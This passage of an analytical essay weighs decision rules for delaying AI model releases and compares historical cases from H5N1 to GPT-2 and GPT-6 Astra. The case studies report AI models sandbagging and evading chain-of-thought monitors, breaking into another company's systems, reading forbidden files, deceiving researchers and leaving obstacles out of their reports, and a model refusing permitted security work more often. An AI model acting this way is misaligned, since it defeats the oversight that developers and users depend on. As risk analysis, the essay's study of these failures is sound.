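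To get a probability for one release from a forecast for the century, a developer needs a view about which models carry the risk. If the whole risk came equally from ten exceptionally capable models, the experts' median would imply a 0.3% chance for each, and the superforecasters' about 0.04%. With the payoffs in the running example, the developer should refuse the release on the first figure and go ahead on the second. If 1,000 models shared the risk equally, the developer should go ahead on either median.

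### Small probabilities without evidence

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell have disagreed about how much evidence a small probability needs. Their dispute began with the value of protecting humanity's distant future. Some estimates of that value assume that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for perhaps a million years. Thorstad called the arguments for this pattern inconclusive. Chappell objected that they don't need to be conclusive, because even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes its expected value enormous.

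Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that it assigns a substantial probability to a bold claim without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can invent bold claims, such as that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most of these claims exclude one another, so nearly all of them must have a probability far below 1%. The gambit also becomes weaker each time an argument uses it. If a danger depends on three independent assumptions and each is given "just 1%", its probability is one in a million. In the running example, such a danger would add only 0.1 to the expected loss.

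Chappell replied that he was making a point about how expected value works, and that the 1% was only an illustration. He argued that showing a claim is probably false doesn't show that its probability is negligible. He also denied that doubters are right by default until someone persuades them, since reasonable people start from different views of what is plausible. He didn't think the Christmas carols example was remotely as credible as a fall in the risk of extinction.

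Chappell and Thorstad are each right about a different step in a release decision. Suppose again that a developer gives a 0.4% weight to the view that its model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous. As Chappell argues, showing that this view is probably wrong changes nothing, because the developer already considers it 99.6% likely to be wrong. But the developer also needs a reason for choosing 0.4% rather than 0.004%, and Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair for that choice. Without evidence, someone else could invent an equally terrible consequence of withholding the model and give it the same weight, and the two would cancel.

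Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why their method doesn't forbid people to drop a pencil. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A developer that can describe how its model would cause harm, and has seen some of the steps in tests, is in a different position. (Vast losses with extremely small probabilities raise a further problem, known as Pascal's mugging.)

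### How far to trust pre-release tests

The best evidence about an AI model's danger often comes from testing before release. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) argues that developers rely too heavily on these tests. It describes OpenAI's original procedure, which rated a model's abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. The highest rating determined whether the company could release the model.

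Häggström's first criticism is that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use. Users kept finding previously unnoticed abilities in GPT-4 after its release in 2023. His second is that a capable model might deceive its testers, for instance by "sandbagging", or deliberately performing worse than it can. He cites experiments from 2024 as a sign that the leading models were close to being able to do this, and adds that OpenAI's revised procedure of April 2025 treated sandbagging as a subject for research and did not yet test for it. His third is that testers have to run a model before they know whether it is safe to run, so a model that was dangerously good at manipulating people would put the testers at risk first.

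Häggström's conclusion that the procedure is circular and therefore "strictly speaking, useless" is too strong for the running example. Suppose a test would catch 80% of dangerous models that behave honestly and none of those that sandbag, with the same 5% false alarm rate as before. The delay is worthwhile if the test catches at least 29% of all dangerous models, so the developer should still wait unless more than about 64% of them would sandbag successfully.

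His argument is a bigger problem for the conclusions that developers draw from a clean result. If 40% of dangerous models would sandbag successfully, the test catches only 48% of dangerous models. A clean result then lowers the chance of danger from one in 2,000 to about one in 3,700, compared with one in 9,500 if none would. This calculation depends on the share of dangerous models that would sandbag successfully, which may well be higher than the share among models in general, because the abilities that make a model dangerous could also help it deceive.

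Häggström gives reasons why tests could fail, but no measured failure rate. The share of dangerous models that tests catch would be hard to measure, because testers need models that they already know to be dangerous. They could train models to hide an ability and count how many they catch, but a model that learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it might be harder to detect.

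## Alternatives to expected value

In the running example, a catastrophe causes a loss of exactly 100,000. Nobody knows the size of a real catastrophe so precisely, and an expected value can depend almost entirely on how an analyst counts the worst cases.

Suppose that 90% of catastrophes would cause a loss of 100,000, 9% a loss of one million, 0.9% a loss of ten million, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss a tenth as likely. At a 0.05% chance of danger, each size of loss adds 45 to the expected loss. An analyst who counts only losses of 100,000 values releasing now at about 55. Including losses of one million lowers the value to 10, and including losses of ten million lowers it to −35. If the series never ends, the expected loss is infinite.

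### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this problem is hard to avoid when evidence about extreme events is scarce. Using 22 studies of warming and some further allowances, he estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, and his theorem concerns how such uncertainty affects cost-benefit analysis.

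Let *C* be consumption two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's level set at 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−γ), where γ is relative risk aversion. If γ is 2, someone living on 1% of today's consumption values an extra unit 10,000 times as highly as someone at today's level. The average of *C*^(−γ) over all possible futures, discounted for time, is the amount that people today should give up to provide one extra unit for certain in the future.

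This average is finite if the logarithm of *C* follows a normal distribution with a known mean *μ* and a known standard deviation *s*. Before discounting, it equals

e^(−γ*μ* + γ²*s*²/2).

But people have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail, so very bad outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. As the logarithm of *C* falls, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially while the probability falls only as a power of that logarithm, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More data thins the tail but never makes the average finite.

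To get a finite answer, Weitzman adds a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on *λ*, which measures how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own end. With γ at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + *λ*) of today's consumption. If *λ* is 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the figure for one person's life, the floor is about 1%. If *λ* is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1%. The dismal theorem is that as *λ* rises without limit, so does the sacrifice people should make today, however much data they have.

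The theorem assumes that society has limited evidence about how widely outcomes vary and starts with beliefs that leave a fat tail. It also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that nobody knows in advance of any firm limit on the damage.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who used his own models to recommend cutting emissions gradually, accepted in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds under limited conditions. His 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains those conditions with a simpler model.

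Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of today's level is proportional to *c*^*a*. Each tenfold fall in consumption is then 10^*a* times less likely, but it makes an extra unit 10^γ times more valuable. The average value of an extra unit is finite if *a* is greater than γ, so in this version the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough relative to people's risk aversion. Weitzman's result is stronger because his power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which gives an even fatter tail.

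Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail is in practice from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate of *a* was 4.2 for falls of more than 15%, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, with a standard error of 0.75. He concluded that the tail isn't fat enough, since an exponent of 3 would require γ to be at least 4. He appears to confuse two exponents in the draft, and for the one he estimated, γ would only need to be at least 3. With the same correction, the estimate for the worst disasters means γ would need to be at least about 2.4, not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman considers plausible. His data are also less reassuring than he suggests because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and countries in crisis could still trade with an undamaged world.

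Nordhaus's other objections are stronger. If an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption falls to zero, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is one in 10^20, which no society would do. The theorem also leaves out policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, their size doesn't affect which policy is best. For the same reason, the shared loss in Tan's model of a race doesn't affect which choice is best.

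Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of these points. He argued that limiting the loss removes the infinity but makes the answer depend on where the limit is set. The expected losses at the start of this section also depend on the cutoff, since stopping one step later turns a release worth 10 into one worth −35. Weitzman wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis but to report how much their results change with different assumptions about extremes.

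He also accepted that society could largely wait and correct its course if greenhouse gases cleared quickly. By his figures, about 35% of any added carbon dioxide remains after 100 years and 20% after 1,000. For an AI release, the equivalent question is whether the developer could withdraw the model before it had done most of its harm.

### Pascal's mugging

A large enough loss can also dominate expected value even when the evidence for it is very weak. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later developed, an unarmed stranger asks for money and promises an enormous reward or threatens an enormous harm. Suppose he asks for 10 and threatens a loss of 100 trillion. If his victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he means it and can do it, the expected loss from refusing is 100, so the victim should pay if he follows expected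 value. If the victim lowers the chance to one in a quadrillion, the stranger can bring the expected loss back to 100 by making the threatened loss 1,000 times larger.

The victim could reply that larger threats are less believable because they are just as easy to make but would be harder to carry out. If the probability of the threat being carried out falls at least as fast as the threat grows, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. But expected value alone doesn't require anyone's probabilities to fall that fast.

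The running example's 0.05% chance of danger is about the chance of tossing eleven heads in a row. People take precautions against events much less likely than that, so the example is not a case of Pascal's mugging. Pascal's mugging fits better as a comparison for the argument that any chance of catastrophe, however small, justifies holding back.

### The devil's deals

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why it is hard to reject such arguments without accepting something else that seems wrong. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to exchange that for 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each exchange seems worth making because it multiplies the years by ten and barely reduces the chance of getting them. After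 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die that night.

Any theory for valuing such gambles must therefore have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A *timid* theory sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large improvement in the prize to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
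- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The trilemma also applies to losses. A regulator with a reckless attitude to losses would accept any certain loss to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently worse disaster. Philosophers also call this attitude fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it for very bad outcomes as well as very good ones. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, and timid if there is.

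### Putting a limit on utility

Bounded utility avoids both infinite expected losses and Pascal's mugging. If no outcome has a utility below −*B*, a threat with probability *p* adds at most *pB* to the expected loss, however large the threatened harm.

The main drawback of putting a limit on utility is timidity about the worst disasters. Suppose the limit is −100,000, human extinction scores −100,000, and a disaster that kills 99% of people but leaves survivors who could rebuild scores −99,000. A government that maximises expected utility would rather accept a 1% chance of extinction than a 1.02% chance of the lesser disaster, since the expected losses are 1,000 and about 1,010. Near the limit, making a disaster much worse lowers its utility by almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on bad outcomes because an extra year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad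 when there have already been many others. They add that, under timid theories, the best choice can depend on events in remote parts of the universe that nobody can influence.

Someone also has to choose the limit, and the decision can depend on that choice. In the running example, waiting for the test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate is better than releasing now only if the catastrophe counts as a loss of more than about 36,000. Someone who set the limit at 30,000 would therefore release now, while someone who agreed with them about everything that might happen but set the limit at 50,000 would wait.

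A person who is only partly convinced that value is unlimited still faces this problem. According to Beckstead and Thomas, anyone who uses expected utility to handle doubts about which theory of value is right must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another approach is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. An online *Summary* of the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work on the far future notes that this would protect people from Pascal's mugging.

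The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one probability. Suppose a developer ignores any chance below one in 10,000. The 0.05% chance of danger is above that threshold, so releasing now is worth about 50. But if the developer splits that chance into ten separate ways the model could cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.005%, it ignores all ten and values the release at 100. It could avoid this by adding up the probabilities before applying the threshold, but it would still ignore a 0.005% risk from each of a thousand releases, which together carry a risk of nearly 5%.

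A threshold also produces timidity. If a disaster's probability is just above the threshold, reducing that probability slightly removes the whole expected loss from the calculation, so the developer might prefer that small reduction to preventing almost all of the harm. The rule may still be useful for dismissing claims that have no evidence, but it is a poor way to dismiss the running example, where the danger is too likely to ignore unless the threshold is very high.

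### Ellsberg's choices

The rules so far assume that the developer can give each outcome a probability. Under ambiguity, the evidence supports only a range or set of probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described choices that show people treat the two situations differently.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black for the same prize. Many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black. The second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in either of those bets. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, but in each case people picked the bet with a known chance of winning.

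Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a rule that allows this pattern. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. A prize of 90 for drawing red has an expected value of 30. The same prize for black could be worth nothing if there are no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 60 whatever the mixture, but "red or yellow" could be worth as little as 30.

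Weitzman suggests that such a rule may be unnecessary for open-ended catastrophes, because expected utility already gives people a strong reason to fear unknown probabilities when the tail is fat. In the running example, however, the loss is limited, and only the mean probability affects the expected value of a release. A developer that wants to be more cautious when the probability is ambiguous therefore needs a rule other than expected value.

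### Three rules for the same release

Take the three views of the danger from earlier, with chances of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The developer can release now, never release, or wait for the test with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. If it waits, it releases the model only after a clean result. The expected value of that plan is

85.5(1 − *p*) − 20,000*p*.

Under minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, the developer chooses the option whose largest regret across views is smallest. An option's regret under a given view is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option under that view.

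| Course | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | Expected value at 0.05% | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 99 | 0 | −9,910 | 50 | −9,910 | 9,910 |
| Wait for the test | 85 | 65 | −1,923 | 75 | −1,923 | 1,923 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

Expected value favours waiting. Maxmin and minimax regret both favour never releasing, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous models, which leaves a very large loss under the worst view. Waiting for a perfect test would be worth 90, 90 and 81 under the three views, so all three rules would favour it. If the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, a developer using maxmin would wait only for a test that caught more than about 99.2% of dangerous models.

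The smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) lies between expected value and maxmin. It keeps the developer's credence in each view but gives extra importance to views under which an option does badly. The developer puts the expected value under each view through a concave function φ, then averages the results by credence:

Σ (credence in view) × φ(expected value under view).

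If φ is a straight line, this gives the same ranking as expected value. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the ranking approaches that of maxmin. One common choice is φ(*x*) = −e^(−*αx*), where a larger *α* means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. If *α* is 0.001, each time an option's value under a view falls by another 1,000, a further unit of loss under that view counts 2.7 times as much.

With the earlier credences of 90%, 9.6% and 0.4%, and *α* at 0.001, waiting is equivalent to a certain payoff of 58, and releasing now is equivalent to a certain loss of about 4,400. When *α* is above about 0.0019, never releasing is better than waiting. At 0.002, for example, waiting is equivalent to a certain loss of 15. The smooth model lets the developer be averse to ambiguity without ignoring how credible each view is. However, it requires both the credences and a value of *α*, and experiments with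 urns can't show how strongly a society ought to dislike ambiguity about catastrophes.

### Which probabilities to admit

Maxmin and minimax regret don't use credences. So a developer that follows either rule would never release the model, even if its credence in the 1-in-10 view were one in a billion instead of 0.4%, as long as it still considered the view possible.

If the developer rules out that view, both ambiguity rules favour waiting for the test, which then has a lowest value of 65 and a largest regret of 14. Expected value now favours releasing immediately, because the mean of the remaining two views is about 0.01%, and at that probability releasing is worth 89 and waiting 83. Both ambiguity rules are still more cautious than expected value.

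The next table keeps 1 in 100,000 as the lowest admitted probability and varies the highest.

| Highest admitted chance of danger | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Release now | Release now |
| 0.03% | Wait for the test | Release now |
| 0.1% | Wait for the test | Wait for the test |
| 0.5% | Never release | Wait for the test |
| 1% or more | Never release | Never release |

In this example, maxmin leads to the same choice as maximizing expected value at the highest admitted probability. The developer switches to never releasing once that probability exceeds about 0.43%. Under minimax regret, it switches at about 0.92%, because it also counts the benefit it would forgo by not releasing a safe model. Whether the developer admits a 1% chance can therefore settle the decision under either rule, even if everyone agrees that 1% is very unlikely to be right.

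Under minimax regret, removing an option the developer would not have taken can also, oddly, change what it should do. If the highest admitted chance of catastrophe is 0.9%, the developer should wait when it is free to release now, but should never release if a law forbids immediate release. This is because the law lowers the regret of never releasing from 99 to 85, below the 95 from waiting.

With the most advanced AI models, analysts may not have imagined the relevant catastrophe, in which case they have no event to assign a probability to. By contrast, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators of a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it.

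Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The United States government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. One exercise describes a car bomb in Atlanta containing radioactive caesium, and specifies the street corner, the wind speed and the weight of explosives. Carpenter and colleagues think the detail can also reduce exaggerated fears, since people have to explain how a disaster would happen. This could help a developer decide whether to include a 1-in-10 view in the set, though the underwriters would still have no past cases to check their estimates against.

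### Partial approval and fear of blame

Regret can also make a regulator restrict or delay a product even when it expects to learn nothing. In *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020), a regulator chooses how widely to approve an innovation, knowing that critics will later compare its decision with the best one in hindsight. The regulator can approve a share *y* of full use, which may mean approving the product in only some markets or approving it after a delay.

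If the innovation could turn out to be better than the status quo by up to *G*, or worse by up to *H*, the regret from approving too little is at most (1 − *y*)*G*, and the regret from approving too much is at most *yH*. The regulator minimises the larger of the two by making them equal, so

*y* = *G*/(*G* + *H*).

For an innovation that could be 100 better or 300 worse than the status quo, the share of full use to allow is 25%. With the payoffs in the running example, it is 100/100,100, or about 0.1%. That figure is also the break-even probability, but the regulator can calculate the share to allow without knowing the chance of danger. In this model, a regulator using expected value would allow full use or none, except in an exact tie. One that considered only the worst outcome would reject any innovation that might be worse than the status quo.

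The formula assumes that harm is proportional to use, so it leads to bad decisions if a single user could cause the whole catastrophe.

Malladi uses the model to explain why regulators hesitate even when the evidence is good. Henry Miller, a former scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recalled that his team was ready to recommend a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor objected that if anything went wrong later, people would say they had rushed it. After companies had submitted all their evidence, the FDA took between a week and 82 months to review their drugs, and it eventually approved nearly all of them. A long review may therefore protect the regulator's reputation without producing any information about the danger, so its length is weak evidence that the delay had quasi-option value.

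### When ambiguity hastens a release

Disliking ambiguity can make a developer either wait longer or release sooner. *Risk, uncertainty, and option exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2011) shows this by applying the multiple-priors model, another name for maxmin with a set of probabilities, to decisions about when to exercise an option. The effect depends on whether the decision-maker is less sure about the payoff from acting or the payoff from continuing to wait.

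In the running example, an ambiguous chance of danger mainly affects the payoff from releasing. If the possible chances range from 0.005% to 0.1%, a developer using maxmin evaluates the release as if the chance were 0.1%. At that chance, releasing is worth about 0, so the developer waits for the test.

Now suppose everyone agrees the chance of danger is 0.05%, but nobody knows how good the test is. Its sensitivity could be anything from 0% to 100%, with the false alarm rate still 5%. Averaged over that range, the sensitivity is 50%, and waiting is worth about 60, compared with 50 for releasing now. A developer using maxmin assumes the test will catch nothing, because its pessimism applies to the test rather than to the model. Waiting is then worth about 35 if the developer relies on the test and 40 if it ignores the results, so it releases immediately.

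Miao and Wang find that someone extremely averse to ambiguity may do best to ignore the value of waiting and act as soon as the expected gain exceeds the cost. A regulator that wants ambiguity to encourage caution therefore has to make the benefits of delay less ambiguous, for instance by showing in advance how many dangerous models its tests catch.

### The precautionary principle

In public policy, people more often appeal to the precautionary principle than to formal rules for ambiguity. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Stronger versions require anyone introducing a new technology to first show that it is safe.

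Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, defend a strong version of the principle but limit it to threats of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They argue that cost-benefit analysis suits local harms, including those from small-scale nuclear power, but not genetically modified crops, which they think could spread and damage ecosystems worldwide. A catastrophe from published model weights would seem to fit their definition of ruin, since anyone can copy the weights and nobody can recall them.

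Their main argument is that repeatedly taking even a small risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain in the long run. But this is true only if the risk of each release stays high enough. If the first release had a 0.05% risk of ruin and each later release had half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 0.1% however many releases there were. The argument is therefore a better reason to make sure that risk falls over time than to refuse every release with any risk of ruin.

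The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every course of action, including inaction. Refusing a new drug may leave patients to die of the disease it would have treated, and rejecting nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In his view, the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

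In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposes a narrower principle against catastrophe. If people can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, it may be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided they also consider the precaution's costs and the risks it creates. Similarly, according to Malladi, a 1981 White House directive told American agencies to judge proposed actions, such as storing nuclear waste, by reasonable projections of their worst possible consequences.

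Worst-case reasoning becomes unstable when precaution could itself lead to catastrophe. Suppose the developer considers two views plausible. In one, the model has a 1-in-10 chance of being dangerous. In the other, that chance is 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1-in-10 chance of an epidemic during the delay. The epidemic would cause a loss of 100,000, and only an immediate release could prevent it. The lowest expected values across the two views are then −9,910 for releasing now, −9,915 for waiting for the test and −10,000 for never releasing.

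A developer using maxmin would therefore release the model at once, because the lowest value of releasing is 5 higher than that of waiting. If the developer put the chance of the epidemic at 9% instead of 10%, the lowest value of waiting would rise to −8,915, and it should wait. To justify either decision, the developer has to argue about how likely the two catastrophes are, which people adopt worst-case rules to avoid.

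## Releases that were delayed or restricted

Scientists and companies have faced decisions like the one in the running example, usually without an agreed estimate of the danger. The best-known cases differ in what people feared, what they held back, and whether they could later reverse the decision.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus seldom passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Critics feared that the methods would lead to a pandemic through an attack or a laboratory accident. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the United States government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions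 but omit the details needed to repeat the work.

A published method cannot be withdrawn, so the delay kept open the choice of whether to publish. It also brought more information to light. Fouchier's team explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and supporters of publication argued that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

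The papers came out a few months late. The pause in this kind of research was probably a greater loss. Flu scientists announced it in January 2012 for 60 days, but it lasted about a year. The board learned mostly about the virus and the benefits of publishing, and much less about how likely anyone was to misuse the methods.

Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 found no workable way to give the full methods to the scientists who needed them while withholding them from everyone else.

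### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. The company feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Commey treats this staged release as the standard example of using time as a policy tool.

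OpenAI couldn't take back any version of GPT-2 once it was out, but it could stop before releasing the next one. It used the nine months of staged release to study the versions already in use and to share the larger ones with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

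Withholding the full model mainly hurt researchers who had to work with weaker versions. The option to withhold it was also losing value, because in August two Brown University graduates published their own copy, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing.

Staged release suited GPT-2 because the feared harms were gradual and the versions differed mostly in degree. Releasing smaller versions first gives much less warning of a dangerous ability that appears only in the largest.

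### An open-weight model in 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI was again about to publish a model's weights, this time for a much more capable model, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release. It was the second postponement, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and didn't know how long they would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

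Anyone with the skill can train published weights further and remove the safeguards, so an ordinary safety test, which measures the model the developer plans to release, isn't enough. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to build the most dangerous version themselves, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to be as capable as possible at breaking into computer systems and, with access to web browsing, at biological tasks relevant to weapons.

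The result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of risk in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models but not a substantial advance on them. OpenAI published the weights as gpt-oss on 5 August, less than four weeks after Altman's announcement.

This is close to a textbook case for delay, because the wait was short, the release was irreversible, and the test addressed the danger that irreversibility creates. However, OpenAI could test only with the training methods of 2025. Somebody may later use better methods to get more capability from the same weights, and the company won't be able to withdraw them.

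### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it meant to keep on its own servers, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

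On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating and named two dangers. Criminals might use the model to attack others, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second danger had a precedent, because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a security test earlier that summer.

By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it used part of that time to learn what Astra could do. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of exploiting known software flaws, but its training data might have included the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

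The rest went on mitigation, and OpenAI reported large improvements. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its rules on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

Less reassuringly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without being caught, though this doesn't show that it did so unprompted.

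OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying customers were to get it within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A stage that short can reveal only faults that appear almost at once. The more important restriction limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to come later.

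OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It was also giving up sales, at least for a time, since it regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was slowing down alone, and its August pause came days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

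### One model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can directly use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic feared that the unrestricted model would help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

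Anthropic had used the same arrangement in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), risky requests to Fable 5 are passed to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. Nachez (2026), in *Same model, different safeguards*, explains that the safeguards are applied when the model runs and are separate from the weights, so Anthropic can tighten or loosen them after release. By September it had reduced the number of harmless requests they blocked, and it let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

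Such a filter is a test applied to each request instead of to the whole model. A false alarm then costs one answer, whereas a false alarm about the model costs everything it could have done. Suppose that in the running example the filter forfeits 5 of the benefit of 100 and blocks 80% of the danger. Releasing the model at once with the filter is worth about

100 − 5 − 50 × (1 − 0.8) = 85,

compared with 50 without the filter and 75 for waiting for the test with 80% sensitivity. The filtered release is better than waiting for that test as long as the filter blocks more than about 60% of the danger.

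Whether a real filter blocks that much depends on where the danger comes from. Vetting users and blocking requests reduces misuse but does much less about a model that acts harmfully on its own. The two versions of Claude share any such tendency because they share their weights. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but because of other recent incidents it now rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low".

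### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company said it did so because the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive the company's researchers.

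This case best meets Adner and Levinthal's requirement of a real later decision. OpenAI had a finished or nearly finished product, a planned launch month and strong competitors, but it still called off the launch when the tests went badly. It kept all its options because no customer had the model yet.

The loss was probably modest. Customers kept GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only the difference between the two models for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In the meantime, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

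It is harder to tell how much safer the successor was. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds much like one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. But the comparison is with GPT-6, so the new model may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1.

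OpenAI relied partly on tighter restrictions instead. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in Chrome and V8, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI acknowledged that the new model refused more by default, which made it less useful for permitted security work.

### From internal use to published weights

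The following table ranks the forms of release from the most reversible to the least.

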